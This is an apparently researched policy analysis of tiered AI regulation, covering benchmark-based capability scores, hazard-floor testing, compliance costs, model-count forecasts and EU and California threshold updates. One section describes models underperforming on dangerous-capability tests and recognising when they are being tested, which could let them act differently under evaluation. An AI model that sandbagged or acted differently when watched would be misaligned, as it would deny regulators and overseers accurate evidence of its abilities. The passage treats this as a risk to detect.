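Their suggested basket has six benchmarks. MMLU-Pro has multiple-choice questions on many subjects, GPQA-diamond has science questions that can take an expert more than half an hour, MATH level 5 has the hardest problems from a mathematics test, and HumanEval has short programming tasks. The other two benchmarks measure how well models work as agents when fixing faults in real software and building machine-learning systems. Each benchmark should be public, widely accepted and cheap enough to run, with a rough limit of $1,000.

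The weights come from principal component analysis, a statistical method for summarising many related measurements in fewer numbers. The regulator first builds a table of many models' scores and puts every benchmark on a common scale by subtracting its average and dividing by its spread. The analysis then finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation between models. If models that are good at mathematics also tend to be good at science and programming, this one sum captures most of the variation. Hobbhahn and colleagues interpret this sum, called the first component, as general capability.

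Their published example uses 33 models and the first four benchmarks. The first component explains 69% of the variation. It weights MMLU-Pro at 2.60, GPQA-diamond at 3.27, MATH level 5 at 2.30 and HumanEval at 1.98. A model's score is the sum of its weighted results minus 5.25.

The benchmark results enter the formula as fractions. For GPT-4o, the reference model, the sum is 2.60 × 0.735 + 3.27 × 0.439 + 2.30 × 0.476 + 1.98 × 0.902 − 5.25, or about 0.98. The published figure, which uses unrounded weights, is 0.99. Any model that scores at least as high as GPT-4o counts as having high-impact capabilities.

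| Model | MMLU-Pro | GPQA-diamond | MATH level 5 | HumanEval | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 79.2% | 66.2% | 95.2% | 97.0% | 3.11 | In |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 76.3% | 55.1% | 66.2% | 88.4% | 1.83 | In |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 71.4% | 44.9% | 60.3% | 82.3% | 1.11 | In |
| GPT-4o (reference) | 73.5% | 43.9% | 47.6% | 90.2% | 0.99 | In |
| Mistral Large | 69.7% | 41.9% | 55.6% | 86.6% | 0.94 | Out |
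| Llama 3.1 405B | 73.2% | 35.9% | 45.2% | 82.9% | 0.52 | Out |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 49.9% | 7.1% | 26.5% | 22.6% | −2.66 | Out |

The example contains both errors that a compute threshold makes. DeepSeek built R1 from DeepSeek-V3, so V3 took less compute than R1's roughly 4 × 10^24 FLOP, which is itself under half of the EU's threshold. Yet V3 scores far above GPT-4o. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B with about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, well over the threshold, but the model falls short.

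Most models would not need the full set of tests. The proposed screening first excludes any model that scores below 65% on MMLU-Pro. The second step sets thresholds of 40% on GPQA-diamond and 45% on MATH level 5, and only the remaining models take the more expensive tests. In the published table, the first step removes 19 of the 33 models. The second removes one or three more, depending on whether a model must fail both tests or only one to be excluded, which the proposal leaves unclear. Every model whose final score is at or above GPT-4o's passes both steps.

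Nine of the 33 models reach the threshold when GPT-4o is the reference, but only two would if the reference were o1-preview, which scores 2.79. Hobbhahn and colleagues chose GPT-4o arbitrarily and leave the choice to the regulator. So the formula can rank models consistently, but someone still has to decide how many count as "the most advanced".

The ranking is fairly stable. When the researchers added random errors with a standard deviation of five percentage points to every result, only about 4% of the pairs of models changed order. But a small error can still move a model near the threshold across it. Mistral Large would have reached the threshold with two more percentage points on MMLU-Pro.

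A more serious failure involved DeepSeek-R1, one of the strongest open models of its time. It scored below small models from 2023 because it kept running out of space before it gave an answer. Hobbhahn and colleagues point this out and call their table a proof of concept. In practice, the mistake would have removed R1 at the first screening step. A regulator using this method would therefore have to give reasoning models enough room to reason and check any result that looks implausibly low.

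The benchmarks have aged quickly. Hobbhahn and colleagues thought that HumanEval was plausibly saturated by May 2025, meaning that leading models scored too close to the maximum for it to separate them, and that MMLU-Pro was nearly saturated. MATH level 5 was close too, since o3-mini already scored 95%. Far stronger models have appeared since, so those three benchmarks can hardly distinguish today's leaders, and the same is probably true of GPQA-diamond. A perfect result on all four gives a score of 4.90, and frontier models would now cluster just below it.

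The researchers expected this and recommend updating the benchmarks, the threshold and the testing instructions every six months. The threshold would normally rise each time, because it has to separate the current leaders from everyone else. The method therefore suits a moving top tier but not a hazard floor, since a dangerous model would fall below the threshold as soon as enough others overtook it.

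### Testing for a dangerous ability

General capability scores are a poor guide to particular hazards. A model well behind the frontier might still help with a cyberattack or a weapon, as Vanschoren points out, and a test of general reasoning would not reveal it. He therefore proposes a second trigger for the EU's top tier, based on tests for specific dangers, which would come close to a hazard floor. But he would reserve the most expensive tests for models that reach a certain level of general capability or that companies intend for high-risk uses, and a small dangerous model might meet neither condition.

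Many existing safety benchmarks also measure the wrong thing for a hazard floor. AILuminate, for example, measures how well a model resists requests for dangerous or illegal help. To decide whether the hazard floor applies to a model, testers need to know what it can do with its safeguards removed.

Tests of hacking ability are the most developed. Testers give the model a system with known flaws and see whether it can break in, so a success is direct proof of the ability. The results can still overstate or understate what a model could do in a real attack. The British AI Security Institute's simulated attacks have no defenders, which makes success easier than in real life. The institute also puts limited effort into getting the best out of open-weight models, so they are more likely to fail in its tests than in the hands of a determined criminal.

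Biological tests usually start with written questions, which are inexpensive to run but only measure knowledge. Simulations approximate the threat more closely. The Frontier Model Forum describes assessments in which novices attempt the main steps of a simulated biological attack, some with the model and some without. The difference between the two groups' success rates is the model's "uplift", or how much the model actually helps.

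Uplift is difficult to measure precisely. Suppose five of 50 novices succeed without the model, and ten of another 50 succeed with it. The model seems to have doubled the success rate. But with groups this small, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −4 to +24 percentage points, so the result is compatible with both no help and a great deal of help. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true increase from 10% to 20%, researchers would need about 200 people in each group.

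### When testers cannot rule the ability out

Developers often try to show that a model lacks a dangerous ability. They state in advance which abilities would be unacceptable without safeguards. If the model fails an easy test that any model with such an ability should pass, they can rule the ability out quickly. Once models start to pass the easy tests, developers have to rely on slower and less conclusive ones.

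In biology, some companies now say they can't rule out that their models substantially help novices, which is a weaker claim than saying that the models do. A developer in this position can add safeguards as a precaution, and a regulator could similarly treat a model as covered until better evidence shows that it needn't be.

Anthropic's rules show how this approach is becoming less reliable. The company assigns each model an AI Safety Level, which determines the safeguards it needs, including measures to prevent help with biological weapons. It released Claude Opus 4.6 at level 3 in 2026. *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2*, a commentary on the model's safety document, agrees with that decision but argues that the process behind it is breaking down. It doubts the process would reliably give the right answer for Opus 5.

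METR has had similar trouble testing whether models can speed up AI research. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these abilities are becoming harder to measure.

Testing is hardest for models whose abilities are near or beyond the limits of existing tests. A hazard floor mostly covers models that come later. If developers and governments have learned by then what a dangerous model can do and how to elicit the ability, smaller models will be easier to test. Testers are most likely to misjudge the first model to reach a hazard, which is a reason not to make the top tier's duties depend on a positive test.

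### Models that score below their ability

A developer might also lower a model's score deliberately, by training it to do badly on a test or by running the test in a way that doesn't bring out the model's best performance. Hobbhahn and colleagues expect companies' concern for their reputation to discourage this, because customers see a low benchmark score as a sign of a weak product.

That deterrent works for general capability but much less well for hazardous capabilities. Few customers choose a chatbot for its knowledge of pathogens, so a developer loses little if its model scores badly on that subject. Hacking falls in between, since security teams will pay for a model that finds flaws. The incentive to score badly is therefore strongest in biology, where the tests are also least conclusive.

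A developer who really removes the dangerous knowledge from a model has complied with the floor instead of evading it. To tell compliance from evasion, testers have to try hard to recover the ability, for instance with better prompts, more time to reason or some additional training. If a little effort brings it back, the floor should apply to the model.

Models might also underperform on tests without their developers intending it. Fable 5.2 tends to recognise tests, which is a warning sign because a model that can tell it is being tested could behave differently in use. This does not show that Fable 5.2 hid any ability. The risk is probably smaller for the modest models that the floor is meant to catch than for the leading models in the top tier.

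Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest using hidden test questions, statistical checks and whistleblower reports to detect manipulation. They also propose that if a regulator gets a substantially better score with the developer's stated methods, the regulator's result should count. For a hazard floor, the regulator should go further and accept the highest credible score that anyone obtains by any method, because criminals aren't limited to the developer's methods.

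## How many models each tier covers, and what that costs

Somebody has to test every model a tier covers, and skilled testers are scarce, so a rule manageable with 20 models may be unworkable with 300. Two research groups have forecast how many models will cross a given compute threshold, but estimates of what the duties cost are much rougher.

### A forecast to 2028

Kumar and Manning made their forecast in April 2025 using Epoch AI's database of notable models. A model enters the database if, for example, it was expensive to train, has over a million monthly users or set a record on a benchmark. The forecast starts with the total computing the world will use for AI and works down to individual models.

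Past data suggested that this total grows 6.3-fold a year, while another analyst expected 3.4-fold. Kumar and Manning gave the second figure three times as much weight, for an average of about 4.1. They assumed developers would use 40% of the compute to train released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. The rest would go to running models and to experiments.

They then divided the training compute among models of different sizes. Between 2017 and 2023, the models in each tenfold range of training compute used about ten times as much in total as those in the range below. Each model also used about ten times as much, so every range contained a similar number of models. The largest run's share of a year's training compute has varied a lot, so they let it vary from roughly 5% to 50%. Their program drew random models until it had used up the compute in each range, and they repeated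 this 1,000 times.

The table gives the median forecast, with the 90% interval in brackets.

| Year | Total above 10^25 FLOP by year's end | Total above 10^26 FLOP by year's end | New models that year within a factor of ten of the largest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 14 (7–25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 15 (6–29) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 16 (7–31) |
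| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 15 (7–35) |

The totals for the fixed thresholds are cumulative, but the last column counts only models released in that year, so comparing 165 with 15 exaggerates the advantage of a moving threshold. Based on the difference between the medians, about 48 new models would cross 10^25 FLOP in 2028 alone, and 34 would cross 10^26. That is still two to three times as many as the moving threshold would cover.

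A moving tier also loses models as the frontier advances. If the largest training run grows 4.5-fold a year, a model that sets the record stays in the tier for about 18 months, while one that barely qualifies leaves almost immediately. The average stay is about nine months, so with 15 new models a year, the tier would hold about a dozen at any time.

Legislators can make the top tier larger or smaller by changing how far below the largest training run it extends. Kumar and Manning expect 6 to 8 new models a year within a factor of about 3 of the largest run, and 20 to 24 within a factor of about 30.

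The method's 90% intervals contained every actual count from 2020 to 2023, but this test is weaker than it sounds because the method was fitted to data that included those years. The intervals were also wide. The one for 2021 included the database's count of 19 models within a factor of ten of the largest run, about twice the median estimate of 9.

A law could cover more or fewer models than forecast. The number could be lower because some models are available only in China and some video generators may not count as general-purpose under EU law. It could be higher because companies that heavily modify somebody else's model could add to the total. The database also misses many smaller models, which matters little for a top tier but a great deal for a hazard floor.

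### Epoch AI's projections and the count so far

Epoch AI published its own forecast a month later, in *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). It uses the same database but a different method. It projects the compute of the largest training run from investment, chip prices and the length of the run, then assumes that other models' compute will be distributed below that level in the pattern seen since 2010.

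Epoch AI expected more models above 10^26 FLOP than Kumar and Manning did. Its median was 10 by the start of 2026, about 30 by the start of 2027 and 80 by the start of 2028, compared with Kumar and Manning's 47 for that last date. By 2030 it expected more than 200, with scenarios from about 60 to 500. But it projected that the number of new models within a factor of ten of the largest run would rise slowly, to only 11 a year by 2030. Under both forecasts, then, a tier tied to the largest run would stay small.

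Epoch AI lists 33 publicly known models at or above 10^25 FLOP, plus 22 that it thinks are below the line but can't rule out. The newest models on the list date from about mid-2025, so it isn't recent enough to test the forecasts fully. Kumar and Manning's forecast for the EU's threshold was on course, since their interval for the end of that year was 32 to 64 models.

The forecasts for 10^26 FLOP look too high. Epoch AI lists only two models above that amount, xAI's Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and the estimate for Opus 4 is speculative. The low end of Kumar and Manning's forecast was three models by the end of 2025 and 12 by the end of 2026. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 used 10^26 FLOP or less, so nearly all of the increase would have had to come from other companies. Those companies may have trained such models without it being known, since many no longer disclose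 their training compute.

The forecast may also have assumed too much growth in the use of AI compute, at 4.1-fold a year. The world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. If use grew at that rate, the total in 2028 would be less than half of what Kumar and Manning assumed, and fewer models would cross any fixed threshold.

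The list also shows how much a single training run can affect a moving threshold. Epoch AI estimates that Grok-3 took 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, several times more than almost any other model. A tier starting at a tenth of that would have included only six of the 25 listed models with a compute figure. It would have left out Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was one of the strongest models of early 2025 and took an estimated 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP.

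Twelve developers made the 33 models, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made 19 of them. A regulator therefore has only twelve companies to supervise, and each company can reuse much of its paperwork. The twelve include some less obvious companies, such as the Saudi oil company Aramco.

The number of models rises quickly below the frontier. The EU uses 10^23 FLOP of training compute as a guide to which models are general-purpose. Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models above that level in May 2025, so a hazard floor that screened every model of that size would have covered hundreds even then. Only 156 of the 324 were notable enough to be included in the database behind both forecasts.

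### What compliance costs a developer

The most detailed estimate comes from *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) by The Future Society, a non-profit that was arguing for tougher rules at the time. It estimates the cost of complying with a draft of the Act that was stricter than the final law. The analysis assumes that a company would need five extra people, paid at San Francisco rates, for three months to test a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, and that testing would take a third longer for each tenfold increase in compute. It adds fees for outside testers and a flat €360,000 for documentation and quality management.

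The Future Society compared these costs with the total investment in building a model, including buying the chips. The last column below instead compares them with the hardware cost of the training run alone, at Heim and Koessler's 2024 rate of about $7 million for 10^25 FLOP, and treats one euro as one dollar.

| Training compute | Internal testing | Outside testing | Documentation and quality management | Total | Share of total investment | Share of training run's hardware cost |
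|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | €363,000 | €101,000 | €360,000 | €0.82 million | 1.34% | About 118% |
| 10^25 FLOP | €483,000 | €138,000 | €360,000 | €0.98 million | 0.42% | About 14% |
| 10^26 FLOP | €644,000 | €410,000 | €360,000 | €1.41 million | 0.07% | About 2% |

The same duties can therefore look trivial or ruinous, depending on what their cost is compared with. For a leading company, investment is a reasonable comparison. Even GPT-4's training run cost about $41 million, according to figures in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), while The Future Society estimates that compliance for a model of that size would cost about €1 million.

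The 1.34% figure is too low for a start-up. It is based on the assumption that anyone training a model with 10^24 FLOP spends €41 million a year on staff, an estimate derived from half of OpenAI's 2022 payroll. A small company that rents its chips would spend far less on staff and nothing on buying hardware, so compliance would take up a much larger share of its budget.

The estimate also leaves out some expensive duties, including protecting a model's weights against theft and monitoring for incidents. It assumes that companies already try to make their models misbehave before release, and counts only the additional testing. That assumption was fair for the companies The Future Society had in mind, but a small developer might not do any such testing yet.

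The higher compliance costs often quoted for the AI Act are for AI systems, which the Act regulates according to their use, so they are a poor guide to the cost of the duties on general-purpose models. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites estimates of up to 17% of the cost of an AI system, and up to €400,000 for some types of system.

*Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (Rinehart, 2025) estimates that New York's RAISE Act would require 1,070 to 2,810 hours of work in the first year and 280 to 1,600 hours a year after that. Rinehart, a critic of the bill at the American Enterprise Institute, based the estimate on the answers of several language models he asked to read it. At the time, the bill still required yearly audits and covered models that cost at least $100 million to train. At a salary of about €425,000 a year, the highest The Future Society used,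 2,810 hours would cost about €600,000, or 0.6% of $100 million.

Language models are a shaky source for such estimates. *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US*, an earlier AEI exercise of the same kind, compared their estimates with the official one for a reporting rule proposed by the Commerce Department. Officials estimated 333 hours of work in the first year, ChatGPT 280, Grok 380 and Claude 1,140. Two of the three model estimates are within a fifth of the official one, which is weak support for AEI's conclusion that officials systematically underestimate costs. The estimates for later years support it better, because all three models estimated more work than officials did.

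Comparable estimates for the EU's Code of Practice and California's SB 53 are hard to find. Complying with SB 53 is probably cheap for the companies it affects most, which have more than $500 million in revenue (California Legislature, 2025). If one of them spent what The Future Society estimates for a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, that would be under 0.3% of its revenue.

None of these estimates includes the cost of delay, which could be larger than any of them. A hypothetical start-up with 50 employees who each cost €200,000 a year would spend about €830,000 on salaries during a month of waiting for test results. That is as much as all the duties priced above for a model trained with 10^24 FLOP. The true loss would be smaller if the staff had other work to do, and larger if a competitor released a similar model first.

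Waiting times depend partly on how many qualified testers and auditors there are. A July 2025 version of SB 53 would have delayed yearly audits until 2030 so that AI auditing, which the California Assembly called a "nascent industry", had time to grow. The final law dropped the audit requirement. Illinois will require audits from 2028, but only of large developers, which limits demand for auditors. A rule that sent hundreds of small developers to the same auditors would raise prices and lengthen waits for everyone.

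### How many models a regulator can examine

The EU's evaluation unit has not grown much since July 2026, when Stan reported that it had 36 people. In late September, the New York Times reported that the AI Office had about 40 people in its AI safety unit and that limited staff and money had hampered enforcement (cited in Uuk 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*).

The unit's 36 people could examine roughly 29 models a year if they did nothing else and each model took 1.25 person-years. This assumed staff time is what The Future Society allows a company for its smallest internal evaluation, five people for three months. Kumar and Manning's medians imply about 32 new models above 10^25 FLOP in 2026 and 48 in 2028, though not all of them will be on the EU market. Examining 15 models near the frontier would take about half of the unit's staff time.

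Eight think tanks have asked the Commission to increase the staff to 160 by 2030, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), a Czech report on their open letter. At the same rate, 160 people could examine 128 models a year, which would be enough for the EU's top tier in 2028 but not for every general-purpose model. AI Founders expects the unit to respond mainly to complaints, instead of checking companies systematically, until it grows.

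In practice a regulator would not examine every model in such depth, because it can read the company's own results and repeat only the tests that look doubtful. But that works only if someone on its staff can recognise a doubtful result, and Uuk reports that the AI Office is still building that expertise.

### The start-up objection

At least for the next few years, the forecasts don't support David Sacks's complaint that the 10^25 FLOP threshold in Anthropic's draft bill "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (reported by 24/7 Wall St.). The top of Kumar and Manning's range for the end of 2028 is 306 models above that threshold worldwide, and the largest companies will have made many of those. Silicon Valley has thousands of start-ups, most of which build products on other companies' models.

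In the longer run, Sacks has a point. A run of 10^25 FLOP cost about $7 million in 2024. If the computing a dollar buys keeps doubling every two years, the same run will cost less than $2 million in 2028 and less than $1 million in 2030, which an ordinary venture-funded start-up could afford. If nobody raises the threshold, it will therefore reach companies it was never meant to cover, though even in 2030 these will be far from "most of Silicon Valley".

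A law's wording can matter more to start-ups than its threshold. The FRONTIER Act's July text, read literally, could cover a start-up that spent a few thousand dollars fine-tuning somebody else's large model. New York avoids much of this problem. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that companies are not frontier developers if they only use, host or license other companies' models, or build applications on them.

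Legislators can also spare start-ups by basing the heavier duties on revenue. The original RAISE Act used a developer's spending on compute, which could have put heavy duties on a new company that had raised a lot of money but sold nothing. The amendments replaced that test with one based on revenue and reduced the penalties, according to National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026). A start-up above the compute threshold now has only the law's lighter duties.

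These answers to Sacks are good for a top tier but weaker for a hazard floor, which has to cover small companies and can protect them only by requiring very little of those whose models turn out to be harmless.

### A budget for a hybrid

Kumar and Manning suggest that governments can cope with growing numbers of models either by lightening the duties on less risky models while hiring more staff, or by excluding some models altogether. A hybrid does some of each, since its top tier excludes most models and its floor imposes only light duties on most of those it covers.

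The budget below compares a hybrid with two single-tier rules for 2028. The numbers of new models near the frontier (15) and above 10^25 FLOP (48) are Kumar and Manning's medians. Heavy duties cost €1.4 million for a model near the frontier, €1.0 million for any other model above 10^25 FLOP and €0.8 million for a smaller one, according to The Future Society. The regulator spends 1.25 person-years on each model with heavy duties, as in the calculation above.

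The figures for the floor are invented for illustration:

- 300 new models a year are outside the top tier but large enough to need screening for listed hazards.
- Screening costs the developer €20,000 and takes the regulator 0.02 person-years, or about four working days.
- 30 of the 300 models have a listed ability, or their testers can't rule it out.
- Safeguards and further testing for each of those 30 cost the developer €500,000 and take the regulator a quarter of a person-year.

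| | Hybrid | Heavy duties for all 315 models | Heavy duties only above 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top tier or heavy duties | 15 × €1.4m = €21m | €268m | €54m |
| Screening | 300 × €20,000 = €6m | None | None |
| Safeguards for listed hazards | 30 × €500,000 = €15m | Included | Included |
| Total cost to developers | €42m | €268m | €54m |
| Regulator's staff | 32 | 394 | 60 |
| Cost to the developer of a small, harmless model | €20,000 | €0.8m | Nothing |

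Imposing heavy duties on everyone would cost developers more than six times as much as the hybrid and require eleven times as many staff as the EU's unit had in July 2026. The duties would also be disproportionate for small companies. A model trained with 5 × 10^23 FLOP, like the Canadian start-up's in the earlier examples, costs about $350,000 in hardware at Heim and Koessler's rate. Screening would add about 6% to that, while heavy duties would more than triple it.

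The single tier at 10^25 FLOP comes closer to matching the hybrid. It costs developers only €12 million more, and small companies pay nothing. But it needs nearly twice as many staff and misses every dangerous model below the threshold.

The comparison depends on the invented figures, particularly the price of screening. If each small developer had to pay for an outside evaluation at The Future Society's lowest price of about €100,000, the hybrid would cost €66 million, more than the single tier at 10^25 FLOP. Screening can be cheap only if someone else has already developed the tests and most of them can be automated. That is realistic for hacking but much less so for biology, where the informative studies need hundreds of people in a laboratory.

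The case for a small top tier gets stronger as heavy duties get more expensive, and The Future Society's figures for those duties are probably low because they leave out security. If heavy duties cost ten times as much and the floor's costs stayed the same, the hybrid would cost €231 million and the single tier at 10^25 FLOP would cost €540 million.

The share of models with a listed ability is likely to grow as that ability gets cheaper to train. A regulator with 36 staff could handle the hybrid until about 15% of the screened models needed safeguards. At 18%, the hybrid would cost developers as much as the single tier at 10^25 FLOP. If all 300 models had a listed ability, developers would pay €177 million and the regulator would need about 100 people.

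## Whether regulators keep the thresholds up to date

A top tier stays at about 15 new models a year only if its threshold keeps up with the frontier. The EU has a legal duty to update its threshold when necessary and has not yet changed it. California reviews its definitions every year, but the first report is not due until 1 January 2027. Both records are short, so older thresholds in banking and internet law are also worth examining.

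### A formula, a review or a power to amend

Legislators can write a formula into the law, so that the threshold changes when some published figure does. They can order officials to review the threshold at set times and recommend changes. Or they can let an agency change the threshold directly.

| Mechanism | Who acts | How long it takes | What can block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic formula | An official who publishes the new figure | Days or weeks, once the data are in | Missing or disputed data; repeal of the formula |
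| Duty to review, as in California | A department recommends, then the legislature decides | About a year from recommendation to effect | Inaction by the legislature, or the governor's veto |
| Power to amend, as in the EU | The European Commission | Drafting and consultation, then usually three to six months of scrutiny | Inaction by the Commission, or an objection from Parliament or member states |

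The mechanisms differ most when nobody acts. A threshold set by a formula still moves, while one that depends on a review or a power to amend stays where it is. Busy officials and divided legislatures often do nothing, so a top tier that relies on either of these will probably lag behind the frontier.

Arnold and Bernardo (2025), of the Institute for Law & AI, warn that legislators tend to leave updating out of AI policy unless somebody champions it. In *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, their comments on a draft of the California report on frontier policy, they call updating perhaps the most important element of an AI policy. They say it meets resistance because companies dislike surprises, legislators fear that an agency will extend its own reach, and state agencies may lack the expertise.

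Legislators can combine the mechanisms. The Joint Research Centre's study, for example, proposed a formula with twice-yearly reviews. For a top tier, a sensible combination would let the formula set the threshold unless the regulator publishes reasons for stopping it. The tier would then stay small even if the regulator did nothing, and the regulator could still step in if one unusual training run distorted the result.

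### The EU's record so far

Article 51(3) sets no date for updating the 10^25 FLOP threshold and leaves the Commission to judge when a change is necessary. In a question-and-answer document, the European Commission says it "may" update the threshold and could also introduce additional ones. By contrast, the Act requires the Commission to review the list of high-risk uses, such as hiring, every year (European Commission, 2025). This is odd, because the list probably goes out of date much more slowly than the compute threshold.

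The Commission changes the threshold by adopting a delegated act, a form of secondary law, after consulting experts from the member states. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, then have three months to object, and either can extend this by three more. An objection from either one stops the change. If neither objects, a change adopted in January could apply by spring or summer.

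The procedure is therefore fairly quick, but the Commission has to start it. In July 2025, the news service MLex reported that the Commission planned to brief member states on an update that September (Bertuzzi 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*). France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. In October, the German government asked for criteria beyond computing power, according to heise online's *Federal government wants to massively revise EU AI rules*.

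By February 2026 the Commission had listed the review among its priorities for the year. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) summarises an internal note that also lists work on the criteria for systemic risk as "de-prioritised", though it was unclear whether the criteria could still be adopted in 2026. The Commission therefore seemed more likely to change the number than to find a better measure.

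In April, the European Commission had still not committed to updating the threshold. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, wrote that experts and EU governments had urged an update and that tens of models would probably cross the threshold in the coming months. Around June, the AI Office published an FAQ explaining how the threshold works, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #103* (2026). The Commission's consolidated text of 27 July still sets the threshold at 10^25 FLOP, a figure based on the technology of 2023. A week later, the Commission gained the power to fine companies under that threshold.

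Reports from the autumn describe staffing, incidents and enforcement, but no new threshold. In October, Uuk summarised reporting that the Commission's leaders had yet to decide whether to tighten AI regulation at all. On 16 November, the AI Office presented a survey of recent model capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research to the Act's Advisory Forum, a body of outside stakeholders (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Officials could use the same evidence to reconsider the threshold, but they have not announced that they will.

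One likely reason for the delay is that the growing number of models is an argument for raising the threshold, while better algorithms are an argument for lowering it. The delay also had a lucky benefit, because a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would have missed most of Anthropic's 2026 models.

Slow lawmaking is a poor excuse for leaving the thresholds unchanged, because the EU amended other parts of the Act in the meantime. The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus in November 2025, and its changes were in the consolidated text eight months later, even though Parliament and the Council had to agree on a full new law. They were under deadline pressure, because rules for high-risk systems were about to apply and the standards that companies needed were not ready. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an implementation timeline updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed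 deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published one of the standards by October 2026. The EU responded by postponing the rules, which shows that lawmakers forced to decide by a deadline may choose to delay.

A fixed date would at least make the duty easier to enforce in court. In 2015 the EU's General Court ruled in Sweden's favor after the Commission missed a December 2013 deadline to adopt criteria for identifying hormone-disrupting chemicals. The Commission still did not adopt them until 2017, nearly four years after the deadline. Under Article 51(3), a government that sued would first have to prove that an update had become "necessary".

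### California's first review

SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether and how to update the law's definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. According to the department's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, the definition of a frontier model should apply to models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development", and the definition of a large frontier developer should apply to well-resourced developers. The review is meant to keep the law aimed at the frontier, which suits a top tier, but it doesn't direct the department to look for dangerous models behind the frontier.

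The department must consult academics, companies, the open-source community and government bodies. It must prefer simple definitions that outsiders can verify and developers can apply before training. Its definitions must also align with any federal definition, as far as that is consistent with the law's purposes.

These criteria favor training compute over capability scores. But the current threshold of 10^26 FLOP misses some frontier models, so the department may have to choose between a definition that is easy to apply and one that covers those models. If Congress adopted the FRONTIER Act's threshold, which is also 10^26 FLOP, the choice could become harder because California would have a reason to keep the same number.

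The department stopped taking public comments on 1 June 2026 and has made no public recommendation so far. In August, California's register of agency reports listed no report as filed under the entry *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*.

The department may only offer guidance to the Legislature, as the California Assembly noted in its analysis of the bill. To change the law, legislators would have to pass an amendment and the governor would have to sign it. Most California laws take effect on the following 1 January, so an amendment based on a January 2027 recommendation would normally apply from January 2028.

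SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required a state agency to issue regulations every year updating the definition of a covered model, according to the bill's digest on LegiPlex. But Arnold and Bernardo write that the final draft had no updating mechanism except an adjustment for inflation. The digest is probably the better guide to the bill. If it is right, California considered letting an agency change the threshold but ultimately provided only for advice on changing it.

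Some supporters of narrow regulation also want regular updates. The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* argues that SB 53's value depends partly on whether the state keeps revising its definition of the frontier as more firms become able to reach it. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment, counts the choice of which companies to cover among the early decisions that will shape for years how California manages AI risks. The first review will therefore matter more than its advisory status suggests, especially because New York and Illinois have similar laws.

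### What developers need to know in advance

A developer plans a large training run months in advance and needs to know then which tier the model will be in, because it has to reserve chips, hire testers and set up security before the model is worth stealing. During the European Parliament and Council's negotiations on the Digital Omnibus, Finland asked for enough advance notice of new requirements, and Ireland preferred fixed, predictable dates. They were discussing the AI Act's deadlines, but the same reasoning applies to a threshold.

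Raising a threshold causes few problems. Suppose the top tier starts at a tenth of the largest training run, which used 2 × 10^26 FLOP, and a company begins a run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP. Its model falls in the top tier. Two months later a competitor discloses a run of 4 × 10^26 FLOP, so the threshold rises to 4 × 10^25 FLOP and the first company's model is no longer in the tier. That company has done some testing that the law no longer requires, which is a modest loss.

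Lowering a threshold is harder on developers than raising one. If a regulator cut a fixed threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP, a company halfway through a training run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP would need protections that are supposed to be in place from the start of the run. It might have to pause the run or break the law by continuing.

Legislators could avoid this by applying the threshold in force when training begins, while letting a company leave the tier if the threshold later rises. This would reduce safety only slightly. If the threshold fell sixfold a year, a six-month run that began just before an update would finish under a threshold about 2.4 times the current one. The law would also need to stop companies from starting a small run early just to secure the old threshold, for example by applying the current threshold after six months or when the planned compute grows substantially.

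A hazard floor can't give the same guarantee. If testers discover after training that a model can guide an untrained person through making a biological weapon, the danger is the same whether or not the developer expected it. Legislators can make the floor more predictable by publishing the list of hazards and the tests, and by allowing a short period for the paperwork, but they should not allow any delay in securing the weights.

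### How far an agency or a formula can change a law

Under the EU treaties, legislators can let the Commission use delegated acts only to supplement or amend "non-essential elements" of a law, and the law itself must define the aims and limits of that power. The Commission can safely change the 10^25 threshold because Article 51(3) expressly provides for it. It can also add benchmarks and indicators.

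The Commission probably could not create a hazard floor by delegated act. The EU AI Act defines systemic risk by comparison with the most advanced models, and the additional thresholds that the Commission mentions would have to work within that definition. New safety duties for less advanced models would also change a basic political choice. The EU could move its top tier by delegated act within months, but it would need a new law to add a hazard floor.

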